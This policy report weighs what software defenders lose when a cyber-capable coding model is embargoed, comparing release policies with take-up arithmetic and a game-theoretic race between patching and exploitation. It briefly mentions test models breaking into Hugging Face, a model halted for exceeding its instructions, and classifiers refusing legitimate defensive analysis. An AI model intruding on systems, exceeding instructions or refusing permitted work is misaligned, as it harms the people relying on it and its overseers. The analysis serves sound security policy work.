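# What Defenders Lose When a Strong Coding Model Is Withheld from Everyone

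## What it means to withhold a coding model from everyone

A coding model is an AI system that reads, writes and changes software. The strongest ones are general-purpose, so a model that can build an online shop can also search a program for a vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid) and write an exploit (working code or a procedure that uses the flaw). During 2026, models became good enough at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that developers began to hold models back. The most complete way to do this is an embargo, which keeps a model from everyone outside the company that made it. That includes attackers, but also defenders, meaning the programmers who write software, the security teams who check it and the administrators who keep it up to date.

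An embargo makes software safer only if attackers lose more than defenders while it lasts. One argument for an embargo is that defenders lose almost nothing from a delay of a few months, because companies buy new tools so slowly. An argument against it is that attackers also lose almost nothing, because they can use another model. Testing these claims requires knowing what a coding model does for each side and how much "withholding" covers.

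### Why one model serves both sides

To judge whether a piece of code is safe, a model has to work out which inputs can reach each line, what the author assumed about those inputs, and whether an outsider can break those assumptions. A programmer can use the answer to change the code so that the assumptions hold, and an intruder can use it to write an input that violates them. Both are fairly short steps from the same understanding, so a developer would struggle to train away the skill of attack and keep the skill of repair. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the general point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the systems that create the risk are also likely to be among the best tools for defending against it.

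The overlap between attack and defence is not total, though. OpenAI has a cybersecurity risk level that it calls "Critical". According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026), a model at that level could, on its own, find unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected real systems, develop exploits for them, carry out sophisticated attacks with little human help, and devise an attack strategy from a broad objective. Software companies pay security firms to find vulnerabilities, and often to develop exploits too, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Planning and carrying out attacks have much less defensive use outside authorised exercises in which a company hires people to attack it.

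A developer that wants to stop attacks without removing the skills that defenders also need can add a misuse classifier, a separate system that detects dangerous requests and blocks or redirects them. The classifier has to judge purpose from text, and either a program's author or a thief may write "Find the flaw in this program and show me that it works."

### The life of a vulnerability

Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that became public in 2014, let visitors read parts of a server's memory. A visitor could send an "are you still there?" message containing some text and a number for the text's length, and the server would send the text back without checking the number. A visitor who sent four letters but gave the length as 60,000 would get back the four letters followed by the next 59,996 characters in the server's memory, which could include passwords or encryption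 keys.

Somebody discovers the flaw by noticing that the server never compares the claimed length with the real one. They might notice this while reading the code, or by sending the server malformed messages until it misbehaves. If an attacker finds the flaw first, it is a zero-day, meaning the maintainers have had no days to fix it. The exploit is a small program that sends the false length thousands of times and searches the returned memory for keys.

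The patch, the software change that removes the vulnerability, is in this case a single check that discards a message if its claimed length exceeds its real one. Other flaws sit deep in a program's design and take months to fix. To test the patch, the maintainers run the exploit against the repaired version and check that legitimate users still get their answers. Then they release a new version. Every organisation that runs the server has to install it, often after more testing of its own, and until then its copy is as vulnerable as before. A large website may restart its servers with the new version the same night, while a hospital device that contains the same library may go unpatched for years, or forever.

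| Stage | What a coding model offers defenders | What it offers attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A search of the whole program for missing checks | The same search, on public code or on the finished program |
| Exploit | Proof that the flaw is real, and a sense of its urgency | A working attack |
| Patch | A draft repair, and a search for the same mistake elsewhere | Very little until the patch is public |
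| Testing | New tests, and a check that the exploit now fails | A check whether a variant of the exploit still works |
| Shipping | Versions of the patch for older releases | A comparison of old and new code, which exposes the flaw |
| Installation | An inventory of affected systems and a plan for updating them | A search for systems that still run the old version |

An attacker needs only the first two stages, while a defender with a flaw in released software needs every stage except the exploit. A model helps least at the last stage, installing the patch, because it cannot give an administrator the downtime or the authority to restart a machine. Once the patch ships, an attacker who had never heard of the flaw can compare the two versions, see the added line and work backwards to an exploit, so a faster patch may start a race between attackers and the administrators who must install it.

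Defenders have advantages of their own. They can start looking for flaws before the software is released, and attackers never get to exploit the ones fixed by then. They also have the source code and the right to run any test they like. Once installed, a patch blocks every exploit that depends on the flaw, so attackers have to find another flaw.

### What defenders go without

An embargo takes away three defensive uses, each at a different point in this sequence. Secure code generation comes before the first stage, when the model writes new code with fewer vulnerabilities. This helps people who never think about security, such as a small business owner who asks for a login page and gets one that stores passwords properly. In code review, the model examines code that a person or another model has written and reports the flaws, ideally before release. Faster patching shortens the time between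 learning of a flaw and having a tested repair.

During an embargo, defenders can still use older models, human reviewers and conventional scanning tools. They can also use open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw because anyone can download and run their parameters. Defenders lose the forgone defensive value, which is the security improvement the withheld model would have given them beyond their best available model. As a hypothetical example, suppose the best available model finds 60 of the 100 flaws in a company's program and the withheld model would find 75. The embargo then deprives the company of 15 findings. The loss is smaller if the company would not have bought the new model in time, or would have left some of the 15 flaws unrepaired.

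Attackers, like defenders, lose the difference in capability between the withheld model and a substitute. A substitute is another model, already available, that does some or all of the same work.

### Four release policies

Under an embargo, the developer still has the model, which may matter because it can use the model to find and fix security issues in its own systems while its customers cannot. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 such issues in its internal systems, according to Amodei's essay, as reported in Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Constantin does not connect the figure to a withheld model. An embargo by one company also has much less effect once a rival releases an equally strong model. Amodei says US developers are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds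 six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Defender-first release gives vetted defenders the model for a period before the public gets it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through its partner programme, Project Glasswing. According to Amodei's account in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), the hold lasted four months. The gain depends on who passes the vetting. A large software company is easy to identify and has staff to act on what the model finds, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used library may be unknown to the developer and unable to keep up with the reports. The risk of leakage also grows with every partner that gets access.

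The other two policies both release the model to all customers at once. One uses a misuse classifier to block cyber requests. Ordinary programming requests still go through, so defenders keep most of secure code generation and a good deal of patching. They are more likely to lose work that looks like an attack, such as confirming a flaw by exploiting it. When the classifier makes a mistake, it either blocks a defender or lets an attacker through. The other policy, unrestricted public release, removes the classifier for everyone, so the outcome depends on how quickly each side uses the model.

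Developers combine these policies or move from one to another. They may also withdraw a model after release, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which takes away a tool customers already use. The label a company gives a delay is therefore a poor substitute for knowing who had access, to which abilities, and for how long.

### Recent delays

OpenAI went through several of these policies with one model in four weeks. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased Astra would reach OpenAI's Critical level. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, so the hold applied inside the company as well as outside. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same day that the company needed a little longer but did not think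 it a good strategy to keep powerful models to "a chosen few". He seems to be objecting to long periods of defender-first release. OpenAI's 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the Astra results and a separate incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This makes Astra a public release with blocks after a short embargo. Astra was still under evaluation when OpenAI announced the hold, so the hold delayed the release by at most 27 days.

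OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September over concerns that its own researchers had raised. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the reason as a balance between the model's capability and unauthorised behaviour. According to a quotation in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. The problem was alignment, which means making a model act as people intend, and had little to do with customers who might misuse it. Defenders waiting for the general release still went without the model. But alignment problems need different remedies from misuse, because vetting users and blocking cyber requests do little about a model that exceeds its instructions when an honest customer is using it.

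Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 is harder to classify, partly because press accounts mix two measures. The first is a pause in releasing models that already exist. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The pause has delayed some launches and will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, which it found were not good enough for more capable models. The second measure delays Anthropic's next model, which does not exist yet. The company moved the start of the model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It wanted the extra six weeks or more to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to copy) and to work on alignment.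 Amodei said no incident had prompted the move.

Johnson conflates the release pause with the pretraining delay and describes a six-week delay to a public release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, does something similar, with a headline about a release above text about a training schedule. Constantin keeps the two separate, as does Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The distinction matters a good deal to defenders because the pause withholds a model they could be using now and has no fixed end. The pretraining delay affects a later model that does not exist yet, which may reach them six weeks late. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from techtrenches.dev, points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month.

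The same commentary says Anthropic released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. The pause therefore either began after that date or did not cover those updates, and Amodei's "recently" is consistent with both.

The public accounts, including Johnson's and Constantin's, also do not establish whether vetted defenders kept access to the paused models. The pause is described as applying to "general release", so partners may have continued using the models, as some had with Mythos Preview. If defenders kept access, the pause is in effect a defender-first release. If they lost it or never had it, the pause is an embargo, and companies that would have used these models to check their code are waiting for a better classifier along with everyone else.

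## How to compare what defenders and attackers lose in a delay

Suppose that the companies waiting for Anthropic's better classifier have no access to the paused models for six weeks. Defenders' losses include the delay to every organisation that will now get the model six weeks late, even those that would not have used it during the wait. A large company, for example, may need more than six weeks just to approve a purchase.

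### Four quantities for each side

Each side's loss depends on how much better the withheld model is than the alternatives, who would have used it and when, how much of their work would have succeeded, and what that work was worth.

The gain is the model's advantage over the best substitute. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (Eslamimehr, 2026) measures loss in the same way for a company that must stop using a software component during a patent dispute. It compares the company's income with and without the restraint, assuming the company responds as well as it can. The company works at reduced capability until the restraint lifts or a replacement is running, whichever comes first, but the calculation also includes longer-lasting losses, such as customers who leave. The case data are synthetic, so only the method is useful here. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*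 (Mosk, 2026) compares Project Glasswing firms mainly with Chinese firms, which could not use Anthropic's models but had Chinese ones. Its estimates therefore measure what Mythos Preview added to the AI tools already available.

Take-up is the share of organisations, or of attackers, using the model at a given time after its release.

The comparison also depends on how much of each side's work takes effect. For defenders, this means fixes that users install. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects that found 1,587 genuine flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 of them to the maintainers, who had patched 75 by 22 May 2026. That is about 5% of the genuine flaws, although the count is early and more patches presumably followed. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they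 could not design fixes fast enough. Nobody knows how many users installed the 75 patches. Attackers waste effort too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that they have to choose a target, get in, stay in and avoid detection.

The last quantity is the value of each unit of work, which for each side depends on what the other can do. Mosk observes that finding a vulnerability is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. If an embargo stops attackers from finding a deep flaw, defenders lose little by missing it too, at least until attackers catch up, but they may lose a great deal if attackers can find it with another model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, has a similar result, in which welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities, not on their level.

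All this is hard to estimate. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, lists relevant factors including the ease and cost of adoption, the balance of resources and the size of the potential harm, but recommends that developers use a model's capability level as a proxy. At best, a capability score measures how much a model helps those who use it. Two models with the same score could have very different effects if defenders adopt one in a week and the other in three years.

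Multiplying the quantities gives each side's loss:

Loss = gain × share that takes effect × value per unit × user-months lost

A user-month is one organisation, or one attacker, using the model for one month. The first three terms only scale the result. The mistake in the argument about slow purchasing is in the user-months.

### A delay moves the whole take-up curve

Let A(t) be take-up t months after release, and let d be the length of the delay in months. An organisation that would have started using the model in month 5 after an immediate release starts in month 5 + d instead, because its budget round, security review and staff training all begin later. Every other organisation also starts d months later, including those that would not have bought anything until long after the delay ended.

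The count also needs an end date, H, when rival models of equal strength arrive anyway and the withheld model stops adding anything. Without a delay, the total benefit up to H is the area under A from 0 to H. With a delay, take-up on any date is what it would have been d months earlier, so the total is the area under A from 0 to H − d. Subtracting one from the other gives the loss:

User-months lost = ∫ A(t) dt, from t = H − d to t = H

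A delay of length d removes the end of the curve, where take-up is highest. The intuition about slow purchasing understates this loss because it is based on the stretch from 0 to d, where take-up is lowest.

An illustrative example shows the size of the mistake. Defenders' take-up rises from zero by 5 percentage points a month, so A(t) = 0.05t. The delay lasts 1.5 months, and rivals catch up after 6 months. The area under A(t) from month 0 to month 1.5 is 0.056 user-months per organisation, or less than two days of use. The area from month 4.5 to month 6 is 0.39, seven times as much. Defenders lose this second area, which is 44% of the 0.90 they would have gained without a delay.

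Slow buyers lose fewer user-months than fast ones, but a larger share of what they would have had. An organisation that starts on release day loses 1.5 months out of 6, or 25%. The share is larger when take-up climbs slowly, because most of the benefit then comes near the end of the period, which is the part the delay removes.

The result depends heavily on the value of H. When Mythos Preview launched, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said the world should prepare for such capabilities to be broadly available in "6, 12, 24 months", according to WIRED's *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*. The table uses those three periods and a shorter one, because Amodei says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Take-up reaches 100% after 20 months and stays there.

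| Months until rivals catch up (H) | Benefit without a delay, in user-months | Loss from a 1.5-month delay | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 75% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 44% |
| 12 | 3.60 | 0.84 | 23% |
| 24 | 14.00 | 1.50 | 11% |

The mistaken figure would be 0.056 in every row. Slow purchasing makes the loss small if rivals arrive before most organisations have adopted the model, as in the top row. But if the developer's lead lasts two years, every organisation has adopted it by the end, and defenders lose the full 1.5 months however slowly they bought it.

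Economists and engineers have faced the same problem with other products. The US telecoms regulator delayed mobile phones for seven to ten years, until 1983. Hausman (1997) valued that delay by asking what the 1983 market would have looked like if the service had already been running for ten years, rather than how many people would have bought a phone in the first year of an earlier launch. After allowing for higher prices, he put the loss to consumers at $33.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars, or $16.7 billion if demand had been only half its 1994 level.

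*Embedded Systems Design* (Vahid and Givargis, 2000), a textbook, models an electronic product's sales as a triangle that rises to a peak and then falls to zero on a fixed date. A late product has less time to climb, so its peak is lower. In this model, a product with a 12-month life loses about 34% of its revenue if it is delayed by 1.5 months, although the delay takes up only 12.5% of its life. For drug launches, *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2025) values a lost day at about $800,000, based on the average daily sales of 645 drugs since launch. Average sales give a better estimate of the loss than launch-day sales, but the estimate may still be too low for a drug that sells best just before its patent expires.

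Counting losses only up to H understates what defenders lose in an embargo, unless organisations get the rival's model quickly, for instance as an upgrade to a product they already have. In the example, 30% of organisations would have been using the model by month 6, and the delay reduces this to 22.5%. A rival's launch at that point does not automatically bring in the missing 7.5%. If the launch does nothing to speed up adoption, organisations stay behind until everyone has adopted, and the loss grows to the full 1.5 user-months.

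### Who can switch to another model

Attackers probably adopt new models much faster than defenders do. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and security chief at the security company Aisle, argues that budgets and purchasing rules rarely hold attackers back, so restrictions hurt security teams more. The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* warns that attackers will keep attacking while banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the best tools.

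But speed alone makes attackers lose more from an embargo. If all of them would have used the model from the first day, a 1.5-month delay makes them lose 1.5 user-months each, compared with 0.39 for defenders. They would lose the same amount if they all started within 4.5 months, because the delay removes use between month 4.5 and month 6. Baloo's conclusion follows only if attackers can quickly switch to something else.

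Suppose, then, that substitutes supply 80% of the gain, so that anyone who switches loses only the remaining 20%.

| Who may use the substitutes | Attackers' loss | Defenders' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.50 | 0.39 |
| Both sides | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Attackers only | 0.30 | 0.39 |

If both sides can switch to a substitute, both losses shrink by the same proportion and attackers still lose almost four times as much. Defenders lose more only if attackers can switch, defenders cannot, and the substitute supplies more than about 74% of the gain. Even in the last row, attackers lose more if rivals catch up within about 4.75 months, because defenders would not have adopted much by then.

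The table counts user-months and assumes that each is worth the same to both sides. In the last row, the result reverses if an attacker's user-month does more than 1.3 times as much harm as a defender's prevents. That margin is small, and nobody has measured the actual ratio. In the row where both can switch, the result reverses only if a defender's user-month matters more than 3.8 times as much as an attacker's. This seems less likely but is possible, since one patch to a common library can protect millions of machines.

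A defender may be unable to use a model that an attacker can. Some companies may be limited to suppliers that their lawyers have approved, or barred from using foreign models. Some may also lack the hardware. Commey notes that anyone can download Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, but that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips.

Misuse classifiers on the commercial models that remain available can also block defenders' requests. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. According to Commey, the models rejected the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Hugging Face is an AI company and could make that switch, but a water utility might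 have had nobody who knew how.

In Commey's own model, the effect of release on each side depends heavily on how fast that side finds a substitute. Each side finds an adequate one at a constant average rate, λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Release adds usable capability only for those who still have no substitute, so the expected addition is q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the coding model is to that side. In one of Commey's examples, the coding model is equally useful to both sides, but defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 per year and attackers at 0.2. After a year, release adds 0.82 for attackers and 0.22 for defenders, and swapping the rates would swap these additions.

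Release can add more to attackers than to defenders even when attackers switch to substitutes faster. If they switch four times as fast but get five times as much out of the model, release adds slightly more to attackers (0.68) than to defenders (0.61). In Commey's analysis, substitutes are either adequate or useless, rather than partly useful like the 80% substitute in the table. This probably makes the two sides look further apart than they are.

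The 80% also doesn't show how much attackers differ. A state that already has an equally strong model loses nothing in an embargo. Commey shows that withholding the model then deprives defenders without changing what the state can do, so the case for withholding has to rest on other attackers and on rare, very large losses. Opportunists, for example, might never find a substitute on their own and would get nearly the whole gain from a public release. Baloo opposes most restrictions but says the best argument for them is that a larger group of people could become able to carry out sophisticated attacks. Baloo worries less about elite state hackers, who already have the skills.

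Defenders who can switch still have to decide whether switching is worth the trouble for six weeks. In one of Eslamimehr's synthetic cases, an airline loses a component of its booking system. A conventional estimate favored accepting worse service and waiting, but the full simulation ranked waiting last of four options. A security team that expects the withheld model "soon" could make the same mistake, especially when the developer has given no date.

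### Preparing during the delay

The shifted curve assumes that organisations make no preparations before release. If they can do all their purchasing work during the delay, take-up jumps on release to where it would have been without the delay. They then lose only the use they would have made of the model in the first 1.5 months, which is the 0.056 from the mistaken calculation. If preparation goes at half its normal speed, the loss is 0.23.

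While a company waits for the model, it can agree a contract, set aside money and decide who will handle the reports. An existing customer of the developer may have done most of this already. The company cannot test the model on its own code, and for some organisations that is the slow part. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that a hospital or utility needs tools and staff experience, both of which take time to build, to supervise a new AI system without disrupting operations. Practice with an older model would presumably help. Ee and Kraprayoon describe restricted access as a buffer that gives society time to adapt but delays the benefits, and warn that the time will be wasted unless somebody uses it to get defensive tools into the organisations that need them.

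An open-ended delay is harder to prepare for, because few finance departments will reserve money for a product with no release date. Where budgets are annual, a six-week delay could have no effect on a company whose next budget round is in the spring anyway, or could set it back a whole year if the launch misses the budget deadline.

A defender-first release also achieves less when defenders are slow. Commey calculates the chance that selected defenders have protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If, on average, defenders take two years to deploy and attackers take three months to find a substitute, that chance is about 11% with a one-year head start and barely higher with an endless one. In a version of Commey's analysis where both sides need time to put a released model to use, immediate open-weight release with safeguards beats a defender-first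 period only when defenders are quicker than attackers. This is a reasonable point in favour of the argument from slow purchasing, though the usual arithmetic behind that argument is wrong.

### When later models slip too

If the developer postpones one launch and releases the next model on schedule, the loss ends no later than that next release. If every later model slips by the same 1.5 months, defenders lose another 0.39 user-months with each generation. At two generations a year, they lose about 0.79 user-months a year for as long as the developer stays behind its old schedule. Anthropic's decision to start pretraining in January could delay every later model in this way, unless the company makes up the time. Existing customers would probably upgrade faster than 5 points a month, which would increase both the benefit of each new model and the loss from its delay.

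Rivals may also delay their models. If they all delay by 1.5 months, H rises from 6 months to 7.5 and the loss from withholding this model rises to 0.51. But attackers would also wait longer for good substitutes, so both sides lose more from a joint delay than from a delay by one company.

### Deferred and permanent losses

So far, this report has counted every lost user-month equally. Some losses are deferred, meaning defenders do the same work later and end up where they would have been. If a model finds an old flaw in March instead of January, the program is exposed for two extra months, and then the loss stops growing. But if an attacker uses the flaw to steal medical records in February, the loss is permanent, because a later patch can't undo the theft.

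A delay is more likely to cause permanent losses in secure code generation than in code review, because programmers keep writing code while they wait. Suppose, again for illustration, that the withheld model would have prevented ten flaws per user-month. The 0.39 user-months lost in the six-week delay would then leave about four extra flaws in each organisation's software. That amounts to 24 flaw-months of exposure if a later review removes the flaws after six months, or 240 if nobody looks at the code again and it stays in use for five years.

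Once released, the model can help undo this by reviewing the code that people wrote without it. But it does little for a device that shipped during the delay and can't receive updates, or for a program whose author no longer maintains it. To limit the permanent part of the loss, the model's developer could offer free reviews of code written during the delay, though somebody would still have to install the patches.

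Attackers' losses can be deferred or permanent too. A gang that would have broken into a company in January may do it in March instead. If the company has patched the flaw by then with the help of an older model, the gang has lost that opportunity for good. An embargo therefore protects more when defenders keep working with the tools they still have.

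## What a game-theoretic model says about the timing of release

The two sides' losses also depend on each other, because attackers and defenders are racing to exploit or patch the same flaws. A patch does the most good if it ships before the exploit is ready, and a new model changes how fast both sides work. Economists studied this race long before coding models existed, when they asked how long to keep a single flaw secret.

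### Keeping one flaw secret

A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software can publish it at once, tell only the company, or tell nobody. Publishing warns users but also informs attackers, while a company told privately may delay the patch. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a public body that gives the company a protected period before publishing the flaw. The best deadline in their model falls between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. It gives the company time to write a patch but is short enough to make it hurry, since attackers may find the flaw on their own in the meantime. The software industry settled on 90 days, sometimes with a 30-day extension.

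Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that finding and reporting flaws helps at all. Suppose nobody else knows about a flaw. Reporting it leads to a patch, which shows attackers where the flaw was, and they attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the researcher stays silent, no harm follows unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which has probability p. That attacker exploits it privately for a while, at a cost of C_priv, and then the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting lowers the expected cost only if

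p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p has to exceed 80%. Rescorla's data suggested a much lower figure. In the best case the data supported, finding half of a program's flaws took about two and a half years, and he could not rule out that the supply of flaws was effectively endless.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied with cleaner data on the OpenBSD operating system and found some sign that its flaws were running out. A later analysis with more data found a slower decline. Ozment also found, from patch announcements for Microsoft products, that different people often discovered the same flaw within a fairly short time. Neither of Ozment's results was conclusive, but together they make Rescorla's very low p hard to defend. *Taking Stock* (2017), a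 later attempt to estimate rediscovery, urged policymakers to examine more rigorously the harms of keeping flaws secret.

Two people who search a program with the same coding model are presumably more likely to find the same flaw than two people working by hand, so public release raises p for every flaw the model can find. If the model is withheld, p stays lower, and Rescorla's inequality then supports the view that defenders lose little by missing those flaws. The inequality doesn't cover flaws that a programmer removes before the software is released. Nobody has to install a patch for those, and attackers learn nothing from the repair.

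Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, in *Network Security*, study the same dilemma from the side of the software company, which must decide whether to disclose a flaw when only some customers will install the update. *The Oracle's Gambit* builds on a later game with a profit-seeking attacker, in which disclosure improves welfare if unknown flaws are so cheap to find that the attacker would attack even without disclosure, and if enough users install the patch. AI makes the first condition easier to meet. But it also weakens the protection secrecy used to give, because attackers can find the flaw themselves or work backwards from the patch within hours. On this argument, the remaining head start comes from having a better model than the attacker.

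### The laboratory's choice and the race that follows

*The Oracle's Gambit*, an October 2026 conference paper by Christoph Landolt and three colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany and the University of Oxford, describes a game with three players. The AI laboratory moves first by choosing a window W, the number of weeks for which defenders have the new model and attackers don't. A window of zero is a public release, and anything from 1 to 48 weeks is a defender-first release. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model for all 48 weeks. This embargo is much longer than the delay of about six weeks that Anthropic announced.

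The defender and the attacker then race over one, two or three flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, which it can then use every week. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also work backwards from it to an exploit, which is called patch-diffing. Each side attempts one step on one flaw per week. Five rates give the weekly chances of finding a flaw, building an exploit, working back from a patch, writing a patch and testing it. Shipping always succeeds, and a side that fails at a step can try again the next week.

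An exploit does one unit of damage in a week when no system has the patch, and half a unit when half of them have it. The defender's welfare is the total damage with a minus sign, less a small cost for each action the defender takes. The laboratory cares about this welfare but also loses something for every week it keeps the model from attackers:

Laboratory's payoff = defender's welfare − c × weeks withheld from attackers

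Backward induction solves the race from the last week to the first. After the last week nothing more can happen, so every position is worth zero. One week earlier, each side knows what each outcome is worth, so it can work out its best move for every combination of the two sides' progress. Those values give the solution for the week before that, and so on back to the start. Repeating this for all 50 policies (49 possible windows and the embargo) shows which has the highest payoff.

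Defender-first release ranks above an embargo whatever numbers are used in the game. Under both an embargo and a 48-week defender-first window, attackers have the old model and the laboratory incurs the same delay cost. The defender has the new model only under defender-first release, and could ignore it if it didn't help. An embargo therefore can't do better, leaving aside the small cost of each action. The game assumes that vetted defenders keep the model to themselves and that the model behaves as intended, so an embargo could do better only if one of those assumptions failed.

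### Putting numbers on the race

The speed of installation comes from published data, which show that software companies took about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw. That is nine weekly rounds, so in the game another ninth of all systems (0.11) gets the patch each week after it ships. Nobody has measured the five success rates, so OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimated them from benchmark results and the developers' documentation while playing five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer.

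A step with a weekly success rate of p takes 1/p weeks on average. With Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, finding a flaw, writing a patch and testing it take 1/0.22 + 1/0.24 + 1/0.29 weeks, and shipping takes one more week, for a total of 13.2 weeks. The last two columns of the table give these averages for when both sides use the same model, without accounting for patch-diffing.

| Model | Find a flaw | Build an exploit | Work back from a patch | Write a patch | Test a patch | Weeks until patch ships | Weeks until exploit is ready |
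|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 10.2 | 7.1 |

The paper says attackers are ready first because they have fewer steps to complete. On these averages, attackers are ready first only from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. With GPT-4o on both sides, the patch ships more than four weeks before the exploit is ready, because each defensive step is much easier than building an exploit. Attackers then catch up because the rate for building exploits rises 6.5-fold between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, while the rates for writing and testing patches roughly triple. If a future model improved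 patching more than exploitation, defenders could regain the lead.

Of the rates varied in the model, those for patch testing and patch writing had the largest effect on both the attacker's success and the defender's welfare. Among the attacker's skills, building exploits mattered most, and working back from a patch to the flaw it fixes mattered least. This suggests that withholding a model that is good at testing patches hurts defenders more than withholding one that mainly finds flaws. Testing is slow for good reason, as Ee and Kraprayoon illustrate with the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024.

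### A worked example

Here Opus 4.6 is the previous model and Mythos Preview is the new one. Each release policy determines who has the new model, and the rates above give the average timing. The last column also accounts for chance. For a single flaw, it adds up the share of systems exposed to a working exploit each week, using the same rates and installation speed. A harm of 5 equals five weeks in which every system is open to attack. The calculation has no end date and again ignores patch-diffing.

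| Who has Mythos Preview | How this comes about | Patch ships (weeks) | Exploit is ready (weeks) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Embargo | 13.2 | 11.7 | 7.4 |
| Both sides | Public release | 10.2 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Defenders only | Defender-first release | 10.2 | 11.7 | 5.0 |
| Attackers only | Public release, before defenders adopt | 13.2 | 7.1 | 10.4 |

In the model, the exploit arrives an average of 1.5 weeks before the patch under an embargo, compared with 3.1 weeks under public release. Defender-first release is better than both because the patch arrives an average of 1.5 weeks before the exploit.

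Ranking the options by expected harm gives the same order, but the embargo's advantage over public release almost disappears. Attackers start earlier when both sides have Mythos Preview, but an unlucky defender who is far behind also catches up sooner, which prevents some of the worst cases. A difference of 0.2 means little when the rates are this uncertain. If the true rate for building exploits with Mythos Preview were 0.18 instead of 0.26, which is within the range of the invented experts' disagreement, attackers would lead by 1.4 weeks after a public release, about the same as under the embargo. Defender-first release has a much larger advantage, with about a third less harm than either alternative.

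Patch-diffing makes fast installation more important under all of these policies. An attacker with Opus 4.6 needs 5.9 weeks on average to work back from a patch, and by then about 65% of systems have installed it. With Mythos Preview, this takes 3.4 weeks, when only 38% of systems have the patch. In the full game with two flaws, diffing accounts for up to 54% of the attacker's exploits, but almost none if installation takes little more than two weeks.

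### What the full game recommends

In the full game, defenders gain little when both sides improve together. As the shared model advances from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency (presumably the share of weeks with an attack) rises from 0.27 to 0.34. But patches arrive earlier and limit the damage, so the defender's welfare improves slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. The paper calls this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

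Keeping attackers on Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview raises welfare to −9.47 and reduces attack frequency to 0.26. With two flaws, the best period of defender-only access is 24 weeks, which raises welfare by 3.48 over public release. This is 93% of the gain from keeping attackers on the old model throughout. A longer period would add little protection, and the laboratory's losses from the delay would continue.

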